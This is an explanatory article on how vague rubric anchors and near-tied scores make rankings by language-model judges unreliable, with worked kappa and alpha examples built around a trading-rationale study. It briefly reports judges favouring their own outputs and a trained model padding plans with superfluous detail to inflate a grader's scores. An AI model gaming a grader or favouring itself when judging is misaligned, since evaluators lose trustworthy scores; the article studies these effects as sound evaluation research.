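# Vague rubric anchors and tied ranks in evaluations scored by language-model judges

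## Judge scores, rubric anchors and the claim that one system outranks another

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI systems. Evaluators use one when no answer key exists, such as when assessing whether a medical reply was considerate or an investment memo prudent. They write scoring instructions, called a rubric, have the judge apply them to hundreds or thousands of outputs, and rank the systems by score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 17.1% used LLM judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes LLM judging as the dominant way of evaluating language models.

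Rankings based on judge scores can be unreliable when systems are nearly tied or when judges disagree about a quality in the rubric. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) ran into both problems. Three LLM judges scored four AI systems on their written reasons for trades, on a scale of 1 to 5. The systems in second, third and fourth place finished between 0.009 and 0.027 points apart. On "constraint awareness", one of the six qualities in the rubric, the judges' agreement was only 0.20 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. A leaderboard made from these scores would have shown a second place and a column for constraint awareness, with no sign that both were unreliable.

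Both faults also occur outside finance. Anand (2026) points out in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that researchers declare one method better than another because it scored 7.4 rather than 7.2 on MT-Bench, a popular set of conversation tasks. The median of 60 published improvements that Anand collected was 0.28 points on a 0–5 scale, but even the most sensitive of the study's four test sets could resolve differences no smaller than about 0.41. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives an example of vague wording from OpenAI's rubric for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. The rubric relies on phrases such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which political traditions interpret differently, so the judge model has to settle on one reading.

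### From an output to a position

A system's leaderboard position results from a series of steps that begins when the system produces an output and a judge reads it alongside the rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. With a holistic rubric, the judge gives one overall verdict. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no checks. Between the two is the analytic rubric, used in ValueBlindBench, with which the judge scores several qualities, called dimensions, separately.

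For each dimension, the rubric has anchors, which are descriptions of what a given score means. Suppose the systems are travel assistants and one dimension is constraint awareness. "A 5 shows excellent awareness of the traveller's constraints" is an abstract anchor because it names a quality but leaves the judge to decide what counts as evidence. An operational anchor describes the observable evidence that earns the score, such as "A 5 lists every cost and shows a total below the traveller's stated budget".

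The dimension represents a construct, the quality that the evaluator wants to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, unlike a person's height. Prudence is a construct, and a 4 for prudence is a score. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) borrow a four-level account from political science to link constructs to scores. The levels are the broad concept with all its meanings, the definition a researcher adopts, the scoring procedure, and the scores. An abstract anchor leaves out the definition, so the judge never receives it even if the evaluator has one in mind.

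A judge panel is a group of LLM judges that score the same outputs. The evaluator averages the judges' scores on each dimension, then combines these averages, often with equal weights, into one aggregate score per system. The evaluator then sorts the systems by aggregate score and makes rank claims, which are statements that one system places above another or holds a given position.

In this invented example, three judges score three travel assistants on two dimensions, and each judge's figure is an average over the same 100 trips.

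| System | Clarity: judges 1 / 2 / 3 | Clarity, average | Constraint awareness: judges 1 / 2 / 3 | Constraint awareness, average | Aggregate | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4.8 / 4.7 / 4.9 | 4.80 | 4.6 / 4.0 / 4.3 | 4.30 | 4.55 | 1 |
| Birch | 4.1 / 4.0 / 4.2 | 4.10 | 4.6 / 3.1 / 3.7 | 3.80 | 3.95 | 2 |
| Cedar | 4.0 / 4.1 / 4.1 | 4.07 | 3.2 / 4.5 / 3.7 | 3.80 | 3.93 | 3 |

The vague anchor causes trouble when judges score travel plans for constraint awareness. Judge 1 gave Birch 1.4 points more than Cedar, and judge 2 gave Cedar 1.4 points more than Birch. Perhaps judge 1 rewarded plans that mention the budget and judge 2 rewarded plans that keep to it. Agreement, meaning how far judges give the same scores to the same outputs (usually corrected for chance matches), looks poor on this dimension. Both systems average 3.80, which is at least 0.6 points away from any score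 either judge gave them. A reader who sees only the averages would conclude that Birch and Cedar respect constraints equally well, but the judges' scores don't support that conclusion.

Birch's aggregate exceeds Cedar's by less than 0.02 points, all of it from clarity, but sorting still places Birch above Cedar. A leave-one-judge-out check recomputes the ranking with each judge removed in turn. Without judge 1, Cedar takes second place by 0.35 points; without judge 2, Birch keeps it by 0.40; without judge 3, the two are exactly level. Alder stays first every time. The check also shows how vague anchors and near-ties can make each other worse. More trips would not usefully settle the order of Birch and Cedar, because two judges with opposite readings of "constraint awareness" would still push the scores in opposite directions, and the result would depend on which judges were on the panel.

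A more accurate table would put Birch and Cedar in a tie-class, a group of systems whose relative order the evidence does not support. Or it would give each a rank interval, the range of positions it could hold given the uncertainty in the scores, which here is second to third. How small a gap should count as a tie depends partly on the study and partly on the reader's purpose. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true score gap that a study of a given size would usually detect, so it shrinks as cases are added. A margin is a gap that the evaluator declares in advance to be too small to matter, so it stays the same however many cases are added. A large enough study might detect a true gap of 0.02 points between two travel assistants, even though a gap that small would not matter to travellers.

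Adding judges offsets one judge's quirks less than one would expect from the size of the panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine supplied about as much information as 2.18 independent judges would, because the nine tended to err on the same items. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

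### Scored higher, would score higher, is better

"Birch outranks Cedar" can mean at least three things, and readers slide between them easily.

The claim that Birch outranks another system can mean that Birch scored higher in this run. Anyone with the score file can check the arithmetic, and it remains true even if the evaluator worded the rubric badly.

It can also mean that Birch would score higher on new trips of the same kind. In that case the 100 trips are a sample, and another sample might have given a different result. *New Report*, a 2026 notice on evaluation statistics from NIST, the US standards agency, similarly separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The uncertainty around generalized accuracy is larger because it also depends on which questions the benchmark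 happened to contain. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST worked with questions that have right answers, but the same reasoning applies to judged scores.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) calls the step from this run to new cases a generalization inference and gives sufficient conditions for it: the test cases are independent of the models, which rules out training on them, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Most benchmarks show no check of the last condition. Only 16.0% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. With LLM judges, "Birch would score higher on new trips" may also hold for these three judges and fail for three others, so anyone making a careful rank claim has to say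 whether it covers other judges.

Finally, it can mean that Birch is better at the thing named, such as respecting constraints or planning good trips, which is what most people want to know. Freiesleben and Zezulka put two further steps between a generalization and this kind of claim. One is extrapolation, from the benchmark to other benchmarks for the same task. The other is conceptualization, from benchmarks to the task itself, which requires that the test describe the task, the cases represent it and the metric reflect success at it. Bean and colleagues use the older term construct validity for how well a score supports claims about the phenomenon it targets. In their review, 78.2% of benchmarks defined the phenomenon, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested. When a quality's definition is disputed, a benchmark author can hardly write an operational anchor for it without taking a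 side.

Educational testers have long made similar distinctions. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) sets out the measurement theorist Michael Kane's argument that anyone who uses a standardized test score makes at least three inferences: scoring, generalization and extrapolation. Scoring, which comes first, is the useful addition here because it is the inference that a vague anchor undermines. If two judges have scored different qualities under one name, a thousand more cases will give a very precise estimate of a mixture of those qualities. A near-tie between systems instead undermines generalization, because even if the scoring is sound, the higher-scoring system might not stay ahead on other cases.

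Agreement among judges, or of a judge with itself, is also not enough to show that one system is better. Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish reliability from validity by the type of error involved. Random error makes scores unreliable and systematic error makes them invalid, and a measure can have one without the other. Norman and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge that always picks the answer it sees first. Its verdicts would repeat perfectly but carry no information about quality. Two of the judges they tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed a milder version of this problem, with repeat reliability above 0.95 and a marked preference for one position.

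A ranking can stay the same even when the scores change. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark. When researchers rebuilt its test set from scratch, models did about 11% to 14% worse than on the original, but their ranking didn't change. However, these models, such as AlexNet and ResNet, were many percentage points apart in accuracy. When experts relabelled the images so that one picture could have several correct labels, the gains of one model over another shrank. The stability of a widely spaced ranking is therefore not evidence that places separated by hundredths of a point are stable.

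### Four trading agents and three judges

Chang and colleagues built their study around a problem in finance. A system that allocates capital gives its reasons when it makes a decision, but the returns that might show those reasons were sound arrive months or years later, mixed with market noise. LLM judges could score the reasons immediately. The researchers examine when a claim based on such scores is fit to report, and do not assess whether any of the systems invests well.

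In each decision cycle, a system received 60 one-minute price bars, a portfolio's state and numerical constraints. It then issued a few trades and wrote a rationale for them. The researchers removed dates and traces of identifiable events from the inputs so that a model could not remember what the market did next. The four systems were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Qwen3-235B. Each completed 50 cycles in each of five market regimes, one of them later than the models' training data, for a total of 1,000 ordinary cycles.

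The researchers also added 100 adversarial controls, which were rationales written to test whether the judges rewarded the wrong qualities. Fifty were long, confident and wrong. The other fifty were correct, cited at least three features of the market data, and were short, with at most 60 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

Three judges scored all 1,100 rationales from 1 to 5 on six dimensions: action coherence, risk alignment, uncertainty handling, position sizing, information use and constraint awareness. Claude scored each rationale three times, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored each once, for a total of 5,500 judge calls. The researchers averaged Claude's three scores before comparing judges, so each judge counted equally. The aggregate score weighted the six dimensions equally.

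The study is a useful worked case because Chang and colleagues fixed the rules before collecting any data. They set agreement thresholds, for the aggregate and for each dimension, that decided whether a result could appear as a headline, only as a finding about the method, or not at all. They specified 36 comparisons in advance (six pairs of systems on six dimensions), with a correction for multiple comparisons. They also committed to adding a fourth judge from outside the panel if removing any one judge changed the order of the systems too much. Rules like these make it harder to justify a threshold of 0.2 after seeing the scores.

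The evaluation has considerable limits. It ranked only four systems, and the only assets were cryptocurrencies. An hour of minute-level prices is also very different from the company filings and multi-year horizons of ordinary investment research. A written rationale may have been invented after the decision, in which case even a perfect judge would be scoring the explanation and not the reasoning that led to the decision.

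Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini are both judges and ranked systems, according to the paper's model tables, though its list of limitations counts only two such judges. Qwen3-235B is the only ranked system that does not judge. Using ranked systems as judges matters because judges can favor their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that even on criteria a program can verify, a judge could be more than 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion when the output was its own. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points above the score that a group of judges gave it. Pooling judges from several model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

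No human panel scored the rationales. Chang and colleagues defend this by arguing that investment experts cannot see future returns either, and may reward a polished memo as readily as a model does. That is a fair reason not to treat experts' scores as correct answers, but a weaker reason to leave experts out, since a handful of them using the same rubric could have helped show whether "constraint awareness" confuses everyone or only language models. All three researchers work at a company, Blossom AI, and propose the protocol for use in procurement and audit, so they have some interest in making it look necessary. Their article prints only fragments of the anchor wording, so readers cannot examine the full text for constraint awareness.

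## How an abstract anchor leads judges to different readings

Chang and colleagues give "considers constraints" as an example of anchor wording that judges can interpret in more than one way. Nearly everyone would agree that a good trading rationale considers constraints, and disagreement appears only when two people score one.

Take an invented portfolio worth $100,000, with $45,000 in bitcoin, $30,000 in ether and $25,000 in cash. Its owner has set three limits. No asset may make up more than 50% of the portfolio, cash may not fall below $10,000, and leverage, meaning the total value of the positions divided by the value of the portfolio, may not exceed 1. An AI system buys another $3,000 of bitcoin and gives this rationale:

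> Bitcoin has recovered over the past hour, but trading is still choppy, so I am adding only a small amount. This keeps the position within its exposure limit, leaves a healthy cash reserve and avoids excess leverage.

Suppose a 5 means "considers constraints thoroughly" and a 1 means "ignores constraints". One judge takes "considers" to mean that the system mentions the limits and lets them shape its decision. The rationale mentions all three limits and gives them as reasons for a small trade, so this judge awards a 5. Another judge takes "considers" to mean that the system checked the trade against the limits. The rationale contains no figures, so this judge can't tell whether the system did the calculations or just wrote what a careful trader would write, and awards a 2. Neither judge has misread the rationale or made a mistake about the trade.

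Suppose a second system makes the same trade and shows only the calculations. Cash falls from $25,000 to $22,000, against a minimum of $10,000. Bitcoin rises to 48% of the portfolio, against a cap of 50%. Leverage is 0.78, against a cap of 1. The judge who wants to see the figures gives it a 5, but the judge who wants to see the limits shape the decision gives it a 3 because the system never explains how the limits affected the size of the trade.

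| Rationale | Judge who credits discussing limits | Judge who credits reconciling figures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 5 | 4.0 |

The arithmetic rationale scores higher on this panel. If the evaluator adds another judge who gives credit for discussing limits, the prose rationale scores higher, 4.0 to 3.67, even though both systems made the same trade. Something similar may have happened in the real study, where the order of the four systems on constraint awareness changed after Chang and colleagues rewrote the anchor to require figures.

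### Where the readings split

The word "considers" caused the disagreement in the example because nobody had defined it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* distinguishes two ways in which a term can be unclear. An ambiguous term has several separate meanings; for example, "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term, such as "tall", has one meaning without a clear boundary. The workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* uses the two words a little differently. In that paper, a task is ambiguous if the instruction lacks the context a reader needs to infer what the speaker meant, and vague if a high-level concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. Someone writing an anchor can fix an ambiguous term such as "considers" by choosing one meaning, and a vague one such as "a healthy cash reserve" by setting a cut-off.

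Judges who agree on what a criterion means can still disagree about where one score ends and the next begins. If a 5 is "excellent" reconciliation and a 4 is "good", a rationale that checks cash and exposure but omits leverage could reasonably get either, or a 3. More descriptive anchors reduce this disagreement but don't eliminate it. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans and had machine-learning experts score the plans from 1 to 10. Their guidelines described an 8 as a clear plan that "only has minor mistakes". The experts still had to decide when a mistake stops being minor, and the average scores were just below 8, at 7.31 before training and 7.89 after it.

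The same study shows how raters can differ when a rubric leaves them to decide whether partly meeting a requirement is enough. Each research goal came with ten specific requirements. During training, an automated grader counted a requirement as satisfied only if it found none of seven general faults, such as vagueness or an overlooked flaw, in the relevant part of the plan. The human experts tended to count a requirement as satisfied if the plan addressed it even imperfectly. A jury of three leading models, given the same guidelines as the experts, agreed with the experts only weakly (0.297 after correcting for chance). Goel and colleagues did not isolate how much of the disagreement came from partial credit, but a rater who passes imperfect attempts will often disagree with one who fails them, even if both read carefully.

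Partial fulfilment is hardest to score when one anchor covers several qualities. One requirement in the study was that a plan address the "inconsistencies, incompleteness, and inaccuracies" of existing software documentation. If a plan addresses only the inaccuracies, one judge could decide that it meets a third of the requirement and another that it fails. The experts also compared plans on broader criteria, one of which combined staying within the stated constraints, respecting preferences and studying important hypotheses. The trained model won 77.1% of comparisons on that criterion, but the figure doesn't show whether its plans kept to the constraints better or studied more important hypotheses.

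Dimensions can also overlap. In the trading rubric, an oversized position could lose marks for position sizing, risk alignment and constraint awareness, so one judge may deduct for it once and another three times.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, measured how much overlap between a rubric's categories can affect its results. Twelve models attempted math problems in eleven languages, and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for evidence of several kinds of failure in each solution. In "compositional collapse", a model identifies a required part of the problem and then drops or misapplies it. In "reasoning drift", the early steps are right and a later step introduces an error that spreads. A solution can do both, and 50.1% of the 1,546 failures had evidence for more than one category. The classifier gave each failure the first label that fitted, and it tested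 for collapse first. Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models. When Beesetty tested for drift first, drift became the most common in eleven of them. Across all the orders that could change the result, collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

When a criterion is negated, a judge can understand the response and still record the wrong score. One criterion in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information. To check their judges, Han and Kim (2026) applied this criterion, numbered C31 in *Agreement Without Alignment*, to an invented exchange. The user says that a clinic directory lists Desk Azure for collecting visit summaries, and asks where to collect one. Instead of answering, the bad response asks for the name of the desk and the type of document, both of which the user has already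 given. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response asks follow-up questions and should fail, but then recorded the criterion as met, adding that this meant the response "fails the rubric requirement". GPT-6 Luna also passed the response, but it returned only a score, so its reason is unknown.

To score C31, a judge has to decide that the response seeks more context, count that as a fail, and record the fail as "false". Haiku got the last step wrong. Strictly speaking, this was an error rather than a second fair reading, because the criterion ends with an instruction to record "false" if any step fails. Han and Kim nevertheless treat it as an ambiguity in how a negated criterion maps to an output value. Either way, the evaluator gets an inverted score. A single invented exchange cannot show how often this happens, but the inversion is easy to remove by rewording the criterion as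 "The response answers without asking the user for more information".

### Telling a bad anchor from a bad judge

Beesetty's results suggest that a judge model can disagree with people because of its instructions rather than a fault in the model. Two native speakers of each language independently looked for compositional collapse in the same set of wrong answers, using a short definition and one example. They agreed with each other fairly well (0.659) but hardly at all with the judge model (below 0.1). Beesetty then gave the same model the speakers' instructions word for word. On the answers that both the model and the speakers labeled, the model's agreement with the second group of speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636.

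Most of the disagreement therefore came from the instructions. The experiment does not show which part of them mattered, since the two versions differed in definition, example and response format. The people and the model also saw the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading.

Some disagreements come from errors in the test items. The Bengali and Chinese translations of two problems had lost the words saying that one character's 702 puppies had spots. The reference answer was 89%, but the translated text supported 11%. The judge model found compositional collapse in 27 of the 32 answers to these versions, while the two groups of speakers found it in 4 and 8. Rewriting the anchor would not have restored the missing words, so reading the items that judges disagree on can help before editing the rubric.

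### When several scores are defensible

A judge that recognizes both readings of "considers constraints" might accept either a 5 or a 2 for the prose rationale. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call it rating indeterminacy when a human or model rater could regard more than one rating of the same item as reasonable or correct. Rating forms usually hide this indeterminacy by making the rater pick one option.

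Evaluators often choose an LLM judge by how well it agrees with human raters. Suppose a comment could fairly be called toxic or not toxic. People who accept both labels might tend to tick "not toxic", while a model that also accepts both ticks "toxic". Their answers differ even though they interpret the comment the same way. Another model might match the human raters because it also tends to tick "not toxic" in borderline cases, and evaluators would choose it for that reason.

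The alternative is to collect response sets, in which a rater ticks every option that seems reasonable. An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), compared the two approaches using online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The researchers calculated how often each of five commercial models, the candidate judges, would agree with the human raters about which comments to allow. The judge selected by the standard approach performed 34% worse than the one selected using response sets.

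That figure depends on an assumption about how often people who chose a category combining "not toxic" with "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues had to assume this share because people had given only single answers. When they assumed 20% or less, the standard approach picked the best judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5. At 30%, Sonnet matched the human decisions on 55% of comments and Mistral Small matched them on 84%. Mistral Small's result rose from 6% to 100% as the assumed share rose from zero to 40%. The case shows that hidden second answers can change which judge looks best, but it gives little idea of how much damage they usually do. The broader published version covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, and reports a loss of up to 31%.

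The earlier version also shows that, even if raters never make careless mistakes, an evaluator cannot recover their response sets from single choices unless the form has an option for every combination of answers they might endorse. On a yes-or-no question, this means adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. In simulations, one rating per item on a form with these options worked as well for selecting judges as three ratings per item on a form without them.

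A scale from 1 to 5 has too many combinations for that, but an evaluator can still ask raters to list every score they could defend for each item in a small trial set. An answer of "4 or 5" suggests that the boundary between adjacent scores is fuzzy, while "2 or 5" suggests that the anchor has two meanings.

### The model's choice of meaning

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* argues that harm can follow when a model silently picks one meaning of a contested term. For example, people decide what counts as hate speech partly by arguing about it. A model that labels a post skips that process and applies one of the competing definitions. People and institutions settle meanings too, but a court gives reasons that others can challenge on appeal, and friends tend to treat each other's answers as open to discussion. Users often take a model's polished answer as final, and the same model applies its reading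 to everyone who asks.

In a ranking, the most serious of these differences is scale. A human marker with an unusual interpretation of "constraint awareness" affects only the rationales that person marks, while a judge model with one affects every rationale in the study and can systematically favor whichever system writes in the way that interpretation rewards. Different judge models may also interpret the term the same way, in which case their scores will agree closely and the evaluator will see no sign that the term can be read differently.

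The paper is conceptual and argues from examples, so it doesn't show how often any of this causes harm. It also concedes that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful. The argument is strongest for phrases like "legitimate viewpoint", where no definition would satisfy everyone with a stake in the answer. It is weaker for a portfolio's limits, because the owner has the right to decide what counts as respecting them.

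In both cases someone has to choose a reading, and it is better for the evaluator to do so openly than to leave the choice to a model during scoring. Asking another model to clarify the anchor does not solve the problem. Han and Kim point out that a procedure that never consults human labels provides no information about which reading the human annotators used, so it may lead the judges to agree on the wrong one. They suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses, and a few human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

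### Does a checkable anchor measure the wrong thing?

The obvious choice for the trading rubric is to require figures. Chang and colleagues propose wording that requires the rationale to show cash minus the trade's cost, exposure divided by the portfolio's value, and leverage compared with its cap. Two judges could hardly disagree about whether a rationale contains those calculations.

They could reasonably object that the operational anchor measures only whether a rationale shows correct arithmetic, when the aim was to measure prudence about limits. Suppose the system buys $4,900 of bitcoin instead of $3,000. Bitcoin is now 49.9% of the portfolio, every limit holds, and a rationale with the correct arithmetic earns a 5. If bitcoin's price then rises by 1% and nothing else changes, the position breaks the 50% cap. A prudent trader would have left more room, but might have written only "small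 purchase, well inside limits", which would score badly.

Systems can also learn to produce the display. Goel and colleagues trained a model to write plans, using rubric scores as the reward and a copy of the original model as the grader. They expected longer plans to score better, so they capped them at 750 words. The grader's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers suspect inflated the weaker grader's scores. Chang and colleagues expect trading systems to adapt similarly once a rubric is public.

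These are good reasons to be careful with operational anchors, but they don't favor abstract ones. The original trading rubric was worded more loosely, and judges using it still didn't credit good judgment that a rationale left unstated. They gave the short, correct control rationales an average of 1.54, compared with 4.35 for ordinary rationales. The prudent trader who wrote one short sentence would probably have scored badly under that rubric too.

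A better approach is to check the trade instead of the text. A program can calculate cash, exposure and leverage from the portfolio and the order, even if the system doesn't show its calculations. Chang and colleagues list such a check as future work. The judges could then score a separate dimension, such as whether the system left sensible room below its limits. The program's result should be labelled "limit compliance", because readers would take "prudence" to mean more than staying within the limits.

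Concrete anchors do not work for every quality. No program can calculate whether a medical reply was tactful, and counting apologies would be a poor measure of tact. An evaluator may sometimes do better to keep a broad anchor, add examples and accept more disagreement between judges.

### Inspecting an anchor before scoring

An evaluator can find many of these faults before any judge scores a real output.

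1. Mark every word that a judge would have to interpret, and write down two meanings that a reasonable colleague might give it. Choose one, put it in the anchor and record the reason.
2. Write down the evidence that separates each score from the next, including what an output earns for meeting part of a requirement.
3. Split anchors that cover more than one quality. Then pick a likely fault, such as an oversized trade, and decide which dimension should penalize it.
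4. Rewrite negated criteria as positive statements, and test them on one obvious pass and one obvious failure.
5. Write one output that has the intended quality but doesn't display it, and another that displays the required evidence but lacks the quality. If the anchor favors the second, change the evidence it requires or rename the dimension.
6. Give two colleagues the anchor and a few invented outputs, and ask each to list every score they could defend. If anyone lists scores as far apart as 2 and 5, go back to the first step.

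## Measuring agreement between judges on each dimension

If two judges read "considers constraints" differently, their scores on that dimension should match less well than their scores on clearer ones. An evaluator can check this once the scores are in. Raw agreement is the share of outputs to which both judges give the same score. On a scale from 1 to 5, it counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5, and it includes matches that happen by luck. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who each use one label for 95% of items and another label for the rest. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

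### Kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck by comparing the judges' actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Chang and colleagues used the quadratic-weighted version, which works with squared gaps between scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the two judges' scores for the same output) ÷ (average squared gap across all pairings of one judge's scores with the other's)

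Suppose two judges score four rationales.

| | Rationale 1 | Rationale 2 | Rationale 3 | Rationale 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The squared gaps are 0, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Pairing each of judge 1's scores with each of judge 2's gives 16 pairs, whose squared gaps average 2.5. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5/2.5, or 0.80. Unweighted kappa, which counts only exact matches, is 0.33 for the same scores. Both versions are 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative below it.

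Quadratic weighted kappa squares the gaps between judges' scores, which assumes that the scale has equal steps. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, point out that the difference between a 1 and a 2 on an essay may not equal the difference between a 4 and a 5. An evaluator can use linear weights instead, but *Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves* (2020) warns that both versions behave oddly on some data.

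Kappa compares two judges at a time, while Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of judges and allows for missing scores. Like kappa, alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it calculates expected disagreement from all the judges' scores pooled together. In the example, the pool is 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The average squared difference between two scores drawn from it without replacement is 2.86. The observed disagreement is 0.5, so alpha is 1 − 0.5/2.86, or 0.825. With many outputs and equally strict judges, alpha and quadratic-weighted kappa are almost the same. They differ when one judge is stricter, because the pool doesn't record which judge gave each score.

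### Six dimensions behind one number

Chang and colleagues first rounded the average of Claude's three scores to a whole number, since kappa needs categories. They then calculated kappa for each of the three pairs of judges and averaged the results.

| Dimension | Average kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Action coherence | 0.9354 | 0.9216 to 0.9510 |
| Risk alignment | 0.8834 | 0.8725 to 0.8949 |
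| Uncertainty handling | 0.7905 | 0.7621 to 0.8203 |
| Position sizing | 0.7626 | 0.7470 to 0.7770 |
| Information use | 0.6037 | 0.5979 to 0.6082 |
| Constraint awareness | 0.2022 | 0.1792 to 0.2256 |
| Aggregate score | 0.7168 | 0.7006 to 0.7330 |

The overall figure of 0.7168 measures how well the judges agree on the aggregate score, so it differs from the average of the six figures above it, which is 0.696. A judge who scores one dimension higher than the rest of the panel and another lower can still give the same aggregate. A reader who saw only the overall figure would therefore have no reason to suspect low agreement on constraint awareness.

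Other evaluations show a similar spread. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Overall kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but those for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

Chang and colleagues had fixed their two publication thresholds, or gates, at 0.4 and 0.2. At 0.4 or above, they could present a ranking or a result on one dimension as a headline finding. From 0.2 up to 0.4, they could report only a finding about the method, such as a problem with an anchor. Below 0.2, they would report only a post-mortem, with no ranking. They describe these cutoffs as decision rules for the study and do not claim that 0.4 is good agreement in general.

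Constraint awareness cleared the lower gate of 0.2 by only 0.0022, and its interval includes values below the gate. The rule used the point estimate, so the dimension counted as a finding about the method. A rule that used the lower end of the interval would have excluded it altogether. Chang and colleagues disclose this but did not adopt that rule because they had not registered it in advance. They also tried cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.25. The aggregate still passed, but constraint awareness fell into the lowest band, since even the top of its interval is below 0.25. Whether the researchers may discuss constraint awareness as a problem with the method therefore depends on exactly where the lower gate is set, but no reasonable cutoff would make it a headline result.

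The upper gate is lenient by other standards. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German public administration, cites the usual thresholds for alpha, 0.67 for acceptable reliability and 0.80 for good. If Chang and colleagues had applied 0.67 to their kappas, information use would have failed too. At 0.80, only action coherence and risk alignment would have passed, and the aggregate would have failed.

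The intervals also look more precise than they are. For the aggregate, Chang and colleagues repeatedly drew five market regimes with replacement from the study's five and recalculated kappa each time. This allows only 126 different combinations, all with the same judges, so the interval shows how agreement varied between these regimes but not how much it would change with another panel.

### Why similar outputs lower kappa

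A kappa of 0.20 may be evidence that the judges read the anchor differently, but a perfectly clear anchor can produce the same value. Rearranging the definition of kappa shows why.

The average squared gap between two judges equals the variance of the first judge's scores, plus the variance of the second's, plus the squared difference between their means, minus twice their covariance. (Variance measures how spread out one judge's scores are, and covariance measures how far two judges' scores rise and fall together.) Under random pairing the covariance disappears and the other terms stay. Dividing one by the other and subtracting from 1 leaves:

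kappa = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance 1 + variance 2 + squared difference in means)

Vaughn and Justice derive an equivalent form. Statisticians who work with continuous measurements call it the concordance correlation coefficient, and *Acoustic and linguistic representations for speech continuous emotion recognition* (2023) gives the formula under that name. In the example with four rationales, the covariance is 1.0 and each variance is 1.25, so kappa is 2/2.5, or 0.80 again.

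Suppose two judges understand the anchor in the same way and are equally strict. Each score is the output's real quality plus an error with a variance of 0.3, which is a typical slip of about half a point, and the two judges' errors are independent. The covariance of their scores is then the variance in real quality. If that variance is 1.0, kappa is 1.0/1.3, or 0.77. If the outputs are more alike and the variance is 0.1, kappa is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The dimension would then be reported as a finding about the method instead of a headline result, even though the judges and the anchor haven't changed.

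Statisticians call this range restriction, and it has misled people about human judges. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, discuss an experiment in which reviewers scored 25 grant proposals. The US National Institutes of Health had already funded all of them, so they differed little in quality. The estimated reliability was exactly zero, which other writers cited as proof that peer review is completely arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues then examined applications covering the full range of quality, 2,076 to the same agency and 72 to another, and found reliability above 0.6 in both sets. Their simulations also showed that with only a few reviewers per proposal, the estimate can be zero even when the true reliability isn't.

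A wide range of scores can also make an anchor look more reliable than it is. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compared two ways of answering questions from research papers and had two judges score the answers on four criteria. The judges agreed most on the criterion with a countable definition, which required an answer to combine at least two papers. Its intraclass correlation, a statistic closely related to weighted kappa, was 0.81. The study takes this as a sign that the design of a criterion affects reliability, which is plausible. But on that criterion one system averaged about 5.3 and the other about 9.7, and two judges can easily agree on a difference that large, whatever the wording.

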